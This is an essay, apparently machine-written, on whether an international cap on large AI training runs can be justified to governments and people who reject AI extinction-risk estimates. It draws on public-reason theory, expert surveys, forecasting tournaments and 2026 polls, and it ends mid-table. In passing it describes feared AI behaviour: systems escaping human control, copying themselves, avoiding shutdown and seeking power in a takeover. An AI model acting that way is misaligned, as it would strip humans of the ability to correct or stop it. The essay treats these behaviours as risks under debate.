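# Justifying Rules Against AI Catastrophe to Those Who Reject the Risk Assessment

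## What it means to justify a rule to people who reject its premises

Some governments, companies and researchers want binding limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they think it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of the people these limits would bind do not believe this. Political philosophers have long studied what could make it right to enforce a rule against people who reject the grounds for it, mostly with religion in mind. Much of their work concerns public justification, which means supporting a binding rule with reasons that each reasonable person subject to it could accept.

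In these debates, an AI catastrophe means human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. People worry most that it would happen through loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and nobody can stop or correct them. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability of such an outcome, and experts' estimates differ widely.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, illustrates the problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that many. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical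 body. Members would refuse to supply countries outside the treaty with AI chips or the machines for making them, and could impose sanctions. They could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work if a country continued towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task). The treaty would legally bind only its signatories, but a country that could not buy the chips would in practice be subject to the limit too.

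Suppose this coalition exists, and a company in a third country wants to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Its government thinks the danger is imaginary. Real governments have taken that position. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", in reply to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had asked for more government oversight. The draft depends on the United States as one of its two leaders, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works with a similar cap and assumes that states willing to negotiate one would already rank the danger with nuclear war. The remaining states would then have to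 be persuaded, and Finke expects signatories to press them to join, since the risk falls on all of humanity.

Four questions about this ban are easily confused. The first is whether the danger is real, which depends on what AI systems will do and not on any treaty or vote. The second is whether the ban is wise. Someone who fears extinction may still think a cap on computation is a poor tool because, on the drafters' own figures, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Someone who does not fear extinction may welcome the cap as a way to limit unemployment. The third question is whether the ban is legitimate, so that the coalition has the right to enforce it on the third country. The fourth is whether anyone has justified the ban to the people who live there.

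### Legitimacy and public reason

Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce binding rules. Social scientists often use the word differently. Max Weber, for example, considered a regime legitimate insofar as its subjects believed in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this descriptive sense from the normative one, which concerns whether the power is rightful. In the normative sense, a ban's popularity does not determine whether it is legitimate. Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice. John Rawls, the American philosopher to whom most of the later literature responds, thought that institutions could be legitimate and still somewhat unjust.

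Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticize writers on automated decision systems for confusing the right to hold power with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. They ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide someone's bail. Joe might be better at predicting who will abscond, but he still has no right to set bail. A coalition with the world's best forecasters could likewise lack the right to impose rules if good forecasts are its only justification.

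Public reason refers both to a family of theories that make legitimacy depend on public justification and to the kinds of reason those theories admit. The theories start from the idea that people are free and equal, so nobody is naturally subject to anybody else's authority, and whoever imposes a rule owes a justification for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a general formula: a coercive law *L* is justified to a public *P* exactly when every person *i* in *P* has a sufficient reason *Rᵢ* to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when something counts in its favour and nothing defeats it. In the example, *L* is the ban on large training runs, and *P* has to include the engineers, ministers and ordinary residents of the third country for the formula to be of any use to them. Including them already stretches the formula, since most theorists have taken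 *P* to be the members of a single state.

### Rawls's test

The best-known test is Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that an exercise of political power is proper only if those who exercise it sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for it are sufficient, and also reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons. The drafters of the treaty would easily meet the first condition, so whether they pass the test depends on the second.

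It rests on what Rawls calls the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must believe that others could reasonably agree to those terms as free and equal people, and not because they are dominated, manipulated or in a weaker position. Understanding the argument for the terms is not enough. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him executed. In the same way, a minister in the third country may follow every step of the argument from machine learning to extinction and still have no reason to accept the ban. And if the country signs because sanctions have begun to hurt, it is agreeing from a weaker position, so its signature doesn't show that the ban has been justified to it.

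Rawls's idea of reciprocity allows a law to bind citizens who think another law more reasonable, provided that officials and citizens have argued and voted on reasons of the right kind. But Rawls was writing about people who share ultimate political power within one constitutional democracy. The people of the third country have no vote in the coalition that cuts off their supply of chips, so the coalition cannot justify the rule to them by saying that they took part in the decision and were outvoted.

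Why not simply treat rejecters as people who have made a mistake? Rawls's answer is the burdens of judgement, the ordinary hazards of reasoning that lead careful and well-meaning people to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives six of them:

- Evidence is often complex and conflicting.
- People can agree on which considerations matter and weigh them differently.
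- Concepts are vague and run into hard cases.
- A person's whole experience of life shapes how he or she assesses evidence and values.
- There are often moral considerations on both sides, which makes an overall verdict difficult.
- No institution can make room for every value.

Several of these hazards fit the AI dispute closely. The evidence concerns machines that nobody has yet built, and "superintelligence" is a vague concept. A reasonable person, in Rawls's sense, offers fair terms, keeps to them if others do, and accepts that these hazards affect everyone's judgement, including their own. Reasonable rejection is rejection by such a person, who also responds to evidence. A social media post that calls the danger a hoax and its believers conspirators gives others nothing to assess, so taken alone it is mere refusal. Other people in the same country may have much better grounds for the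 same conclusion.

Rawls used the burdens of judgement mainly to explain lasting disagreement about religion, morality and the good life. He dealt with facts more briefly. In his view, citizens arguing in public should rely on plain, widely available truths, and may appeal to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (*Political Liberalism*, quoted by Badano and Bonotti (2020) in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*). He excluded elaborate economic theories when economists dispute them. This standard works well enough for settled facts such as the boiling point of water, but gives little help with a probability of extinction on which experts disagree. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016), in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, point out that Rawls never explained when science counts as uncontroversial or why controversial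 science should be excluded.

If only moral premises needed public justification, the coalition would have nothing left to justify, because nearly everyone in the AI dispute agrees that human extinction would be terrible. In *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, Bellolio (2025) answers two defences that liberal philosophers give for this position. Some hold that factual beliefs are too remote from a person's identity to matter as moral and religious beliefs do. Bellolio replies that factual beliefs are often part of a worldview, and that a factual claim which decides whether the state will coerce people should meet the same standard as a moral one. Others hold that factual disputes are easy to settle because we can ask the experts. He replies that citizens also disagree about what counts as reliable knowledge.

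The second reply, about claims that determine whether to coerce, seems the hardest to escape in the AI case, where the decision depends almost entirely on a probability estimate. Bellolio observes that exempting facts would also allow a government to refuse to act on climate change by declaring it a hoax, without violating public reason. The same exemption would allow a coalition to impose a ban based on an unexplained ten per cent estimate, or a president to dismiss the risk entirely.

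### Between consent and correctness

Justifying a rule to someone is different from getting their consent. Laws against murder do not need murderers' agreement, and people often withhold assent for poor reasons. The 2022 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who lists laziness, obstinacy and confusion among these reasons. A chip maker cannot defeat the case for the cap merely by disliking its effect on sales. Theorists therefore idealise, asking what a person would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned better.

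For a disputed risk, a great deal depends on how much better informed and better reasoned we imagine people to be. If we imagine the sceptical minister with perfect information, the minister knows whether superintelligence would kill everyone and accepts the ban exactly when its factual basis is sound. The test then measures only whether that basis is correct, and the actual minister's views play no part. If we imagine the minister with no extra information, every stubborn refusal becomes a veto. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and a leading critic of these theories, suspected that there was no stable position between actual agreement and plain rational justification. Gaus thought there was. His idealised citizens start from the values of the real people they represent and do only a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. Such a minister has read the main arguments and corrected any plain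 errors, and might remain unconvinced. If the views of people who reject the risk assessment are to count in justifying the ban, some moderate standard like this one is needed.

A ban can be correct or publicly justified without being both. The coalition might be right about the danger but have its proof in classified files that no outsider has seen. The ban may then be wise, but the people of the third country, reasoning well from the evidence available to them, still lack sufficient reason to accept it. Or public evidence of danger might convince every careful reader and later turn out to come from a faulty experiment. The ban would then have been publicly justified until the evidence was discredited, even though it rested on a mistake.

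### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Theorists also disagree about whether everyone must accept a rule for the same kind of reason. On consensus views they must, though this requirement is usually mild. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Albert supports a law because it promotes equality of opportunity, and Betty supports it because it protects religious freedom. This meets the requirement if everyone recognises both as valid considerations. On convergence views, Albert and Betty may each rely on a religious doctrine that the other rejects, as long as each has a sufficient reason to accept the law. The usual comparison is with trade. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, the exchange is justified to both although they want different things.

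The distinction matters for the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear that AI will escape control, but they note that others might support one because of unemployment, misuse or instability between the great powers. A convergence theorist can accept all of these reasons. A consensus theorist can accept them too if all the parties could recognise each one as a consideration, and they could surely recognise an interest in jobs or peace. The two views disagree about reasons that depend on private standards, such as a religious objection to building minds. Most consensus theorists would exclude these with an accessibility test, which requires that people be able to assess a reason by standards they share.

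Convergence helps the proponents of a ban less than it may appear to. If unshared reasons can support a rule, they can also defeat one, so a single member of the public with a good enough reason against the cap would leave it unjustified, even if nobody else shares that reason. Separate reasons also make it harder to agree later on when to raise or lift the cap. The agreement needs a condition for doing so, and Finke notes that signatories must agree on why they limited AI if this condition is to track the real risk. A government that joined to protect jobs will not want the cap lifted merely because engineers have learned to keep AI systems under control.

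### Whether truth should suffice

The main objection to all these theories is that none of this should matter if the danger is real. Raz's own account of authority supports the objection. On that account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an authority is legitimate over people when they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The residents of the third country have strong reasons to stay alive. If the ban protects them and their government's optimism does not, the coalition has at least some claim to rule them, whatever they believe. The critic adds that a politics that sets aside part of the truth can arrive at false principles. For example, if sinners really do go to hell, lawmakers who are barred from appealing to hell will permit many things they ought to forbid.

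Defenders usually reply that one can restrict appeals to the truth and still care about it. Courts want correct verdicts, yet they exclude hearsay and do not force spouses to testify against each other, because other values limit how we may pursue the truth. Rawls went further and held that a "zeal to embody the whole truth in politics" is incompatible with democratic citizenship. In practice, anyone who acts on the principle that truth suffices acts on what they believe to be true. This applies equally to a president who is sure of a hoax and a coalition that is sure of a threat. The critic can answer that only the one who is right is entitled to act. That may be so, but neither can use that answer to settle the dispute with the other.

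Still, the comparison with courts is weaker for extinction than for most things. A legal system that excludes hearsay lets some guilty people go free, but it survives. If the coalition's estimate is sound, giving up its ban because it lacked an acceptable justification would mean accepting a real chance that everyone dies, and nobody could correct the error afterwards. A defender of public reason can accept all of this. Few values are as widely shared as staying alive, so the coalition may appeal to that value freely, but it must still justify its estimate to the third country.

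## How far the risk estimates diverge and why argument has not closed the gap

The coalition would have to choose a risk estimate before it could justify one to the third country. Published estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. They also cover various outcomes and periods, so two people who both say 10% may be predicting quite different things.

### Surveys and tournaments

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which later put the same question to AI models, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because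 a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the median is a poor guide to what any particular researcher thought.

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on subjects such as geopolitics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, reports their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts also differed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

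Both exercises predate most of the AI systems now in use. Their nearest successor is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June 2026 round, which included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. If AI progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100. If progress is slow, the figure is 2%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for this outcome were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The two panels had different members, and the newer figures depend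 on a scenario, so the comparison doesn't show whether opinion has shifted.

The newer figures show how much of the dispute could come from expectations about speed. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and ignore anything in between. If one is 90% sure that progress will be rapid and the other only 10% sure, they should put the overall risk at about 9% and 3% respectively. Those estimates differ threefold, whereas the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed almost sixfold on the same outcome.

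Superforecasters also think AI will probably do serious harm. In the 2026 round, their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, against 62% for the experts. But the superforecasters in the tournament doubted that the harm would extend to the whole species.

### Individual estimates in 2026

Several prominent researchers gave risk estimates in the autumn of 2026. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports two from September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as intended) at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable".

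In October Hinton gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20%, this time for the next few decades. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had already dismissed that figure as based on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. On this reading the number means "far from negligible", and it would be a mistake to base a policy on the difference between 10% and 20%.

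Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of three lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of "AI takeover" within three years. He defines this as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people who want to stop them are powerless (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition does not require extinction. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). His three-year estimate, near 50%, assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

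Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a still higher estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, a 70% chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone could accept either conditional estimate and still think the danger small, because they expect companies or governments to change course in time. Klainerman also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who estimated about 50% but gave no period.

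These statements show that some of the people closest to the technology hold such views. They don't show how common the views are, because journalists quote people like these partly for their striking numbers. A minister in the third country who asked what "the experts" think would find respectable support for both 0.4% and 50%.

### What happened when people argued

Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money by persuading others, but the organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Perhaps they had not listened to each other closely enough. To find out, the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and had them work on the question of AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

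The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" AI experts. The concerned experts came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, where worry about extinction is common. Both groups read, held video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

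At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the higher estimate had gone from 250 times the lower one to just over 160 times. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

The organisers checked several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was unlikely to be the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Differences in short-term expectations also explained little. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes they found, in 2030, would close the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average. The two sides even agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the probability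 at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, whereas the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

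The result shows that informed people can remain this far apart after weeks of good-faith effort. It doesn't measure how often this happens, because the organisers picked people for their strong disagreement. The eleven who rejected the risk assessment had read the arguments, so a proponent would be wrong to assume that everyone who rejects it simply hasn't read them.

Argument seems to work better on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty discussed earlier, spoke at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers of 89 attendees before and after. They answered a question close to the one from 2023, but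 were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%, though most attendees (61%) did not change their answer.

Of the 15 attendees who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median risk estimate beforehand was already ten times that of the researchers in 2023. There was no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the paper. The event is therefore weak evidence that the arguments are sound, and somewhat better evidence that hearing them for the first time has more effect than hearing them again.

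### Where the two sides part

A survey of experts should show whether unfamiliarity explains part of the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, about a tenth of those he contacted. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that humans could always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the second saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would come to protect itself and seek control.

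The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals, including their own survival. Field suggests that AI safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But the lack of concern could also come first, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to learn about it. Safety researchers were themselves somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with standard machine learning concepts. Ignorance may explain much of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, but it doesn't explain the disagreement that remains among well-informed people, such as the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who had read the arguments and remained unconvinced.

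In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and found that the models had invented nothing. The models then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other.

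The models searched each contradictory pair for root disagreements, those that do not depend on another disagreement. The table compares how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a dispute. Definitions make up the remainder.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Past technologies met with countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
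| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause | Many good AI systems can make failures recoverable | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure.

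Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and most of these pairs never spoke to each other, so some of the contradictions might disappear in conversation. Speakers also leave values unstated more often than anything else, and a model may fill them in incorrectly. Still, Koçak and colleagues found that values mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions, so the method can detect conflicts of value where they exist. The smaller role of values in disagreements about risk also agrees with the 2023 collaboration, in which people had weeks to bring out any hidden moral differences.

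Bellolio rejected the defence that public justification concerns only moral premises. On the evidence here, a theory limited to those premises would leave out most of what people in this dispute disagree about.

People also disagree about how to decide under uncertainty, which neither study addresses directly. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* treats much of the existential risk debate as a dispute of this kind, between those who would coordinate in advance as a precaution and those who would experiment and adapt. Two ministers might both accept the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. One assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone, multiplies 0.12% by the world's population to get an expected loss of roughly ten million lives, and wants strict limits. The other thinks a state should not restrict anybody because of a probability that small and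 uncertain. They agree about the facts, the forecast and the value of human life, so more research on AI would not resolve their disagreement unless it changed the estimate a great deal.

### Whether the disagreement is deep

The philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced the term "deep disagreement" in a 1985 essay. He observed that ordinary argument relies on a large stock of shared beliefs and on shared ways of settling the rest. Two people who disagree about the height of a building, for example, can measure it. People in a deep disagreement lack this common ground because they differ over the background propositions that determine what counts as a reason. A dispute isn't deep merely because it is heated or because somebody is stubborn. Fogelin's examples included abortion. He thought that no rational argument could resolve such a dispute, even though both sides may be unbiased, consistent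 and precise.

Michael Lynch later made the idea more specific by concentrating on basic principles about which methods to trust. If one person dates the Earth by the fossil record and another by scripture, neither can defend their method without relying on it. Richard Feldman objected to Fogelin's pessimism, arguing that people who find that neither side can support its starting point can still rationally suspend judgement. His reply helps less with an AI treaty, because a minister may suspend judgement about extinction, but the company in the third country will still either train its model or not.

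The 2023 collaboration is the best evidence that the AI dispute is deep, because the participants were informed and understood each other but remained far apart. They also disagreed about method. If one person thinks a chain of theoretical steps can support a 20% chance of catastrophe, and another thinks such chains almost never predict anything, one more theoretical argument will impress only the first. The essay on unreliable probabilities argues that forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they started with because so little evidence bears on the question.

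Other findings from the same project count against this reading. Both groups said they would change their estimates depending on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group finds that AI has developed capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group said they would worry less if years passed without it. People in a fully deep disagreement could not agree in this way on what the evidence would mean. But each side would change its estimate only a little, and the two groups' top questions were mostly different. The concerned group's were about whether alignment research succeeds, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that visibly seeks power.

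Both sides want to avoid extinction, reason in probabilities and are willing to learn from demonstrations. Their one deep disagreement therefore seems to be about how much theory can establish before any demonstration exists. The case for the ban depends on the answer, because its supporters want the ban in place before the danger is visible.

Even this difference may be shallower than it seems. One reader of the collaboration's results pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only about AI. If so, they don't have a different general standard of evidence, and a critic could fairly ask them to apply their usual standard to AI. The institute lists this as an open question, which researchers could settle by asking the same people about unrelated topics.

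If the two sides moved closer as AI develops, without either winning the argument, that would also suggest an ordinary disagreement. Something like this has happened with expectations of AI's general importance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panel members' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The top of the scale, 10, stands for changes like the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters on the panel now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than the experts do. But people can agree about how important AI will be and still disagree about whether it will kill them, as the 2023 groups did.

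Track records might also help. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median predictions for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were largely accurate among a group of forecasters, most of whom saw a serious risk of disaster. A sceptic can reasonably reply that predicting test scores for one year is a different skill from predicting what superintelligence would do to humanity. That reply would be much weaker if proponents and rejecters agreed beforehand which forecasts would count, and then adjusted their estimates in light of the results. If each side instead claimed to have expected every result, the case for calling the disagreement deep would be much stronger.

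Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration resolve in 2030. Christiano's three years end in November 2029.

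## Whose rejection counts, governments or the people they govern

In the example so far, a minister has spoken for the whole third country. But the minister may think the danger is imaginary while most residents fear it, or the reverse. The coalition then needs to know whom it owes a justification. In the formula for public justification, the public *P* could consist of roughly 200 governments or about eight billion people, and the same ban might be justified to one group but not the other.

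### Governments as representatives of peoples

Rawls addressed relations between societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). In his theory of domestic justice, he had imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. Here, the parties represent whole peoples and do not know how large, strong or rich their own people is. Rawls thought they would agree on eight principles, one of which is that "Peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them." If the draft treaty's limit on chips in practice binds a country outside the treaty, it seems to violate this principle.

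Rawls wrote of peoples rather than states because states have traditionally claimed a right to wage war for their own interests and to treat their populations as they like. Liberal democracies count as peoples, and so do societies he called "decent", which need not be democratic but are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members through the groups they belong to. Their officials must also respond to dissent.

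If the third country is liberal or decent, the coalition owes the country's representatives a justification. An engineer there who wants to train the model has to complain to their own government. This is how treaties normally work, and it respects self-government because the residents argue among themselves before anyone speaks for them.

Cosmopolitan critics such as the philosopher Thomas Pogge object that it is the members of a people who live or die, not the people itself. If 51% of voters elect a government that dismisses the danger, the other 49% face the same danger and have no standing to complain to anyone abroad. Rawls thought that refusing to treat decent peoples as equals would breed contempt and resentment. That is a good reason for tact towards their governments, but it doesn't answer the complaint of the 49%.

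### Every person as an addressee

In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), Pogge holds that individual people are the ultimate units of moral concern, that each counts equally, and that they count for everyone, not only their compatriots. Applied to public justification, this view means the coalition owes a sufficient reason to each reasonable person the ban affects.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh reached a similar result through an argument about coercion. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a state must justify them to both. If the coalition were one seller among many, it could fairly say that declining to sell chips coerces nobody, but it wants to close off the whole supply and threatens sanctions.

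Justifying a rule to every person is difficult because nobody can answer on behalf of eight billion people. Some of them will certainly have good grounds for rejecting any particular cap, as the well-informed sceptics of the 2023 collaboration probably would. If each person has a veto, hardly any worldwide rule can pass. If the coalition instead works out for itself what people would accept on reflection, it can overrule an elected government and call this respect for that country's residents. Individuals could then have less say than before, even though the view was meant to protect them from their governments.

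### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for something in between. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) concerns bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules without a world electorate. Buchanan and Keohane deny that the consent of states is enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no acceptable alternative to signing. They also think global democracy is out of reach for now. Their standard asks several things of an institution:

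- Democratic states continue to consent to it.
- It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise obtain.
- Its conduct roughly matches its own stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and they can contest its goals and terms.

The draft treaty does not fit this standard well. China, one of the two countries leading it, is not a democracy, so its signature would do little to make the institution legitimate. The treaty's technical body would also want to keep some of its findings secret, because details of dangerous research could help others repeat it.

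A deeper difficulty is that judgments of the ban's benefits depend on the risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 20% will think the ban hugely beneficial, while someone who puts it at 0.12% may think it does more harm than good. Applying the standard would therefore require first settling the estimate that the third country rejects. Buchanan and Keohane expect people to disagree about what institutions should do, so they put great weight on information and challenge from outside. But this approach works best when an institution's results become visible over time.

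*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), their earlier article on preventive war, proposes that states wanting to attack a threat before it materialises should make their case to an international body beforehand and submit to an impartial review afterwards. Inspectors can look for the weapons after such a war, but reviewers of a successful AI ban would have no superintelligence to inspect, so both sides could go on believing what they believed before.

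### What people told pollsters in 2026

On any of these views, it helps to know what residents think, if only to see whether their government represents them. In September 2026, Public First polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for the news organisation Politico about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% rated the risk as at least moderate and 22% to 33% rated it as very low or nil, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* that the French figure was 62.3% and that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

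Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September for the American part of the poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

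Surveys of more countries covered other questions. Gallup has so far published results from 37 countries. In 25 of them, most adults who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. In 34, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. A Gallup scientist told Gault that worry about AI appeared to be "a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results from France or Germany.

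Five days before Gallup, the Pew Research Center published a 37-country survey with a much gloomier headline, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). It describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. The two results are compatible, because a person can enjoy using a chatbot, expect it to make life easier and still think it will put many people out of work. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness nearly equal worldwide, often in the same people.

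None of these headline results concerns extinction. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, for a separate survey (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but that answer could reflect worry about unemployment rather than extinction. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review that draws mainly on surveys from North America and Europe, warns against generalising from them to other regions. The coalition would therefore have very little evidence about whether Nigerians fear extinction, though it would have a fair amount about Canadians.

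### Why a poll is not a public justification

Even in the United States, the number of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question asked. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern. The table compares their results with those from Politico's poll.

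| Source | Date in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
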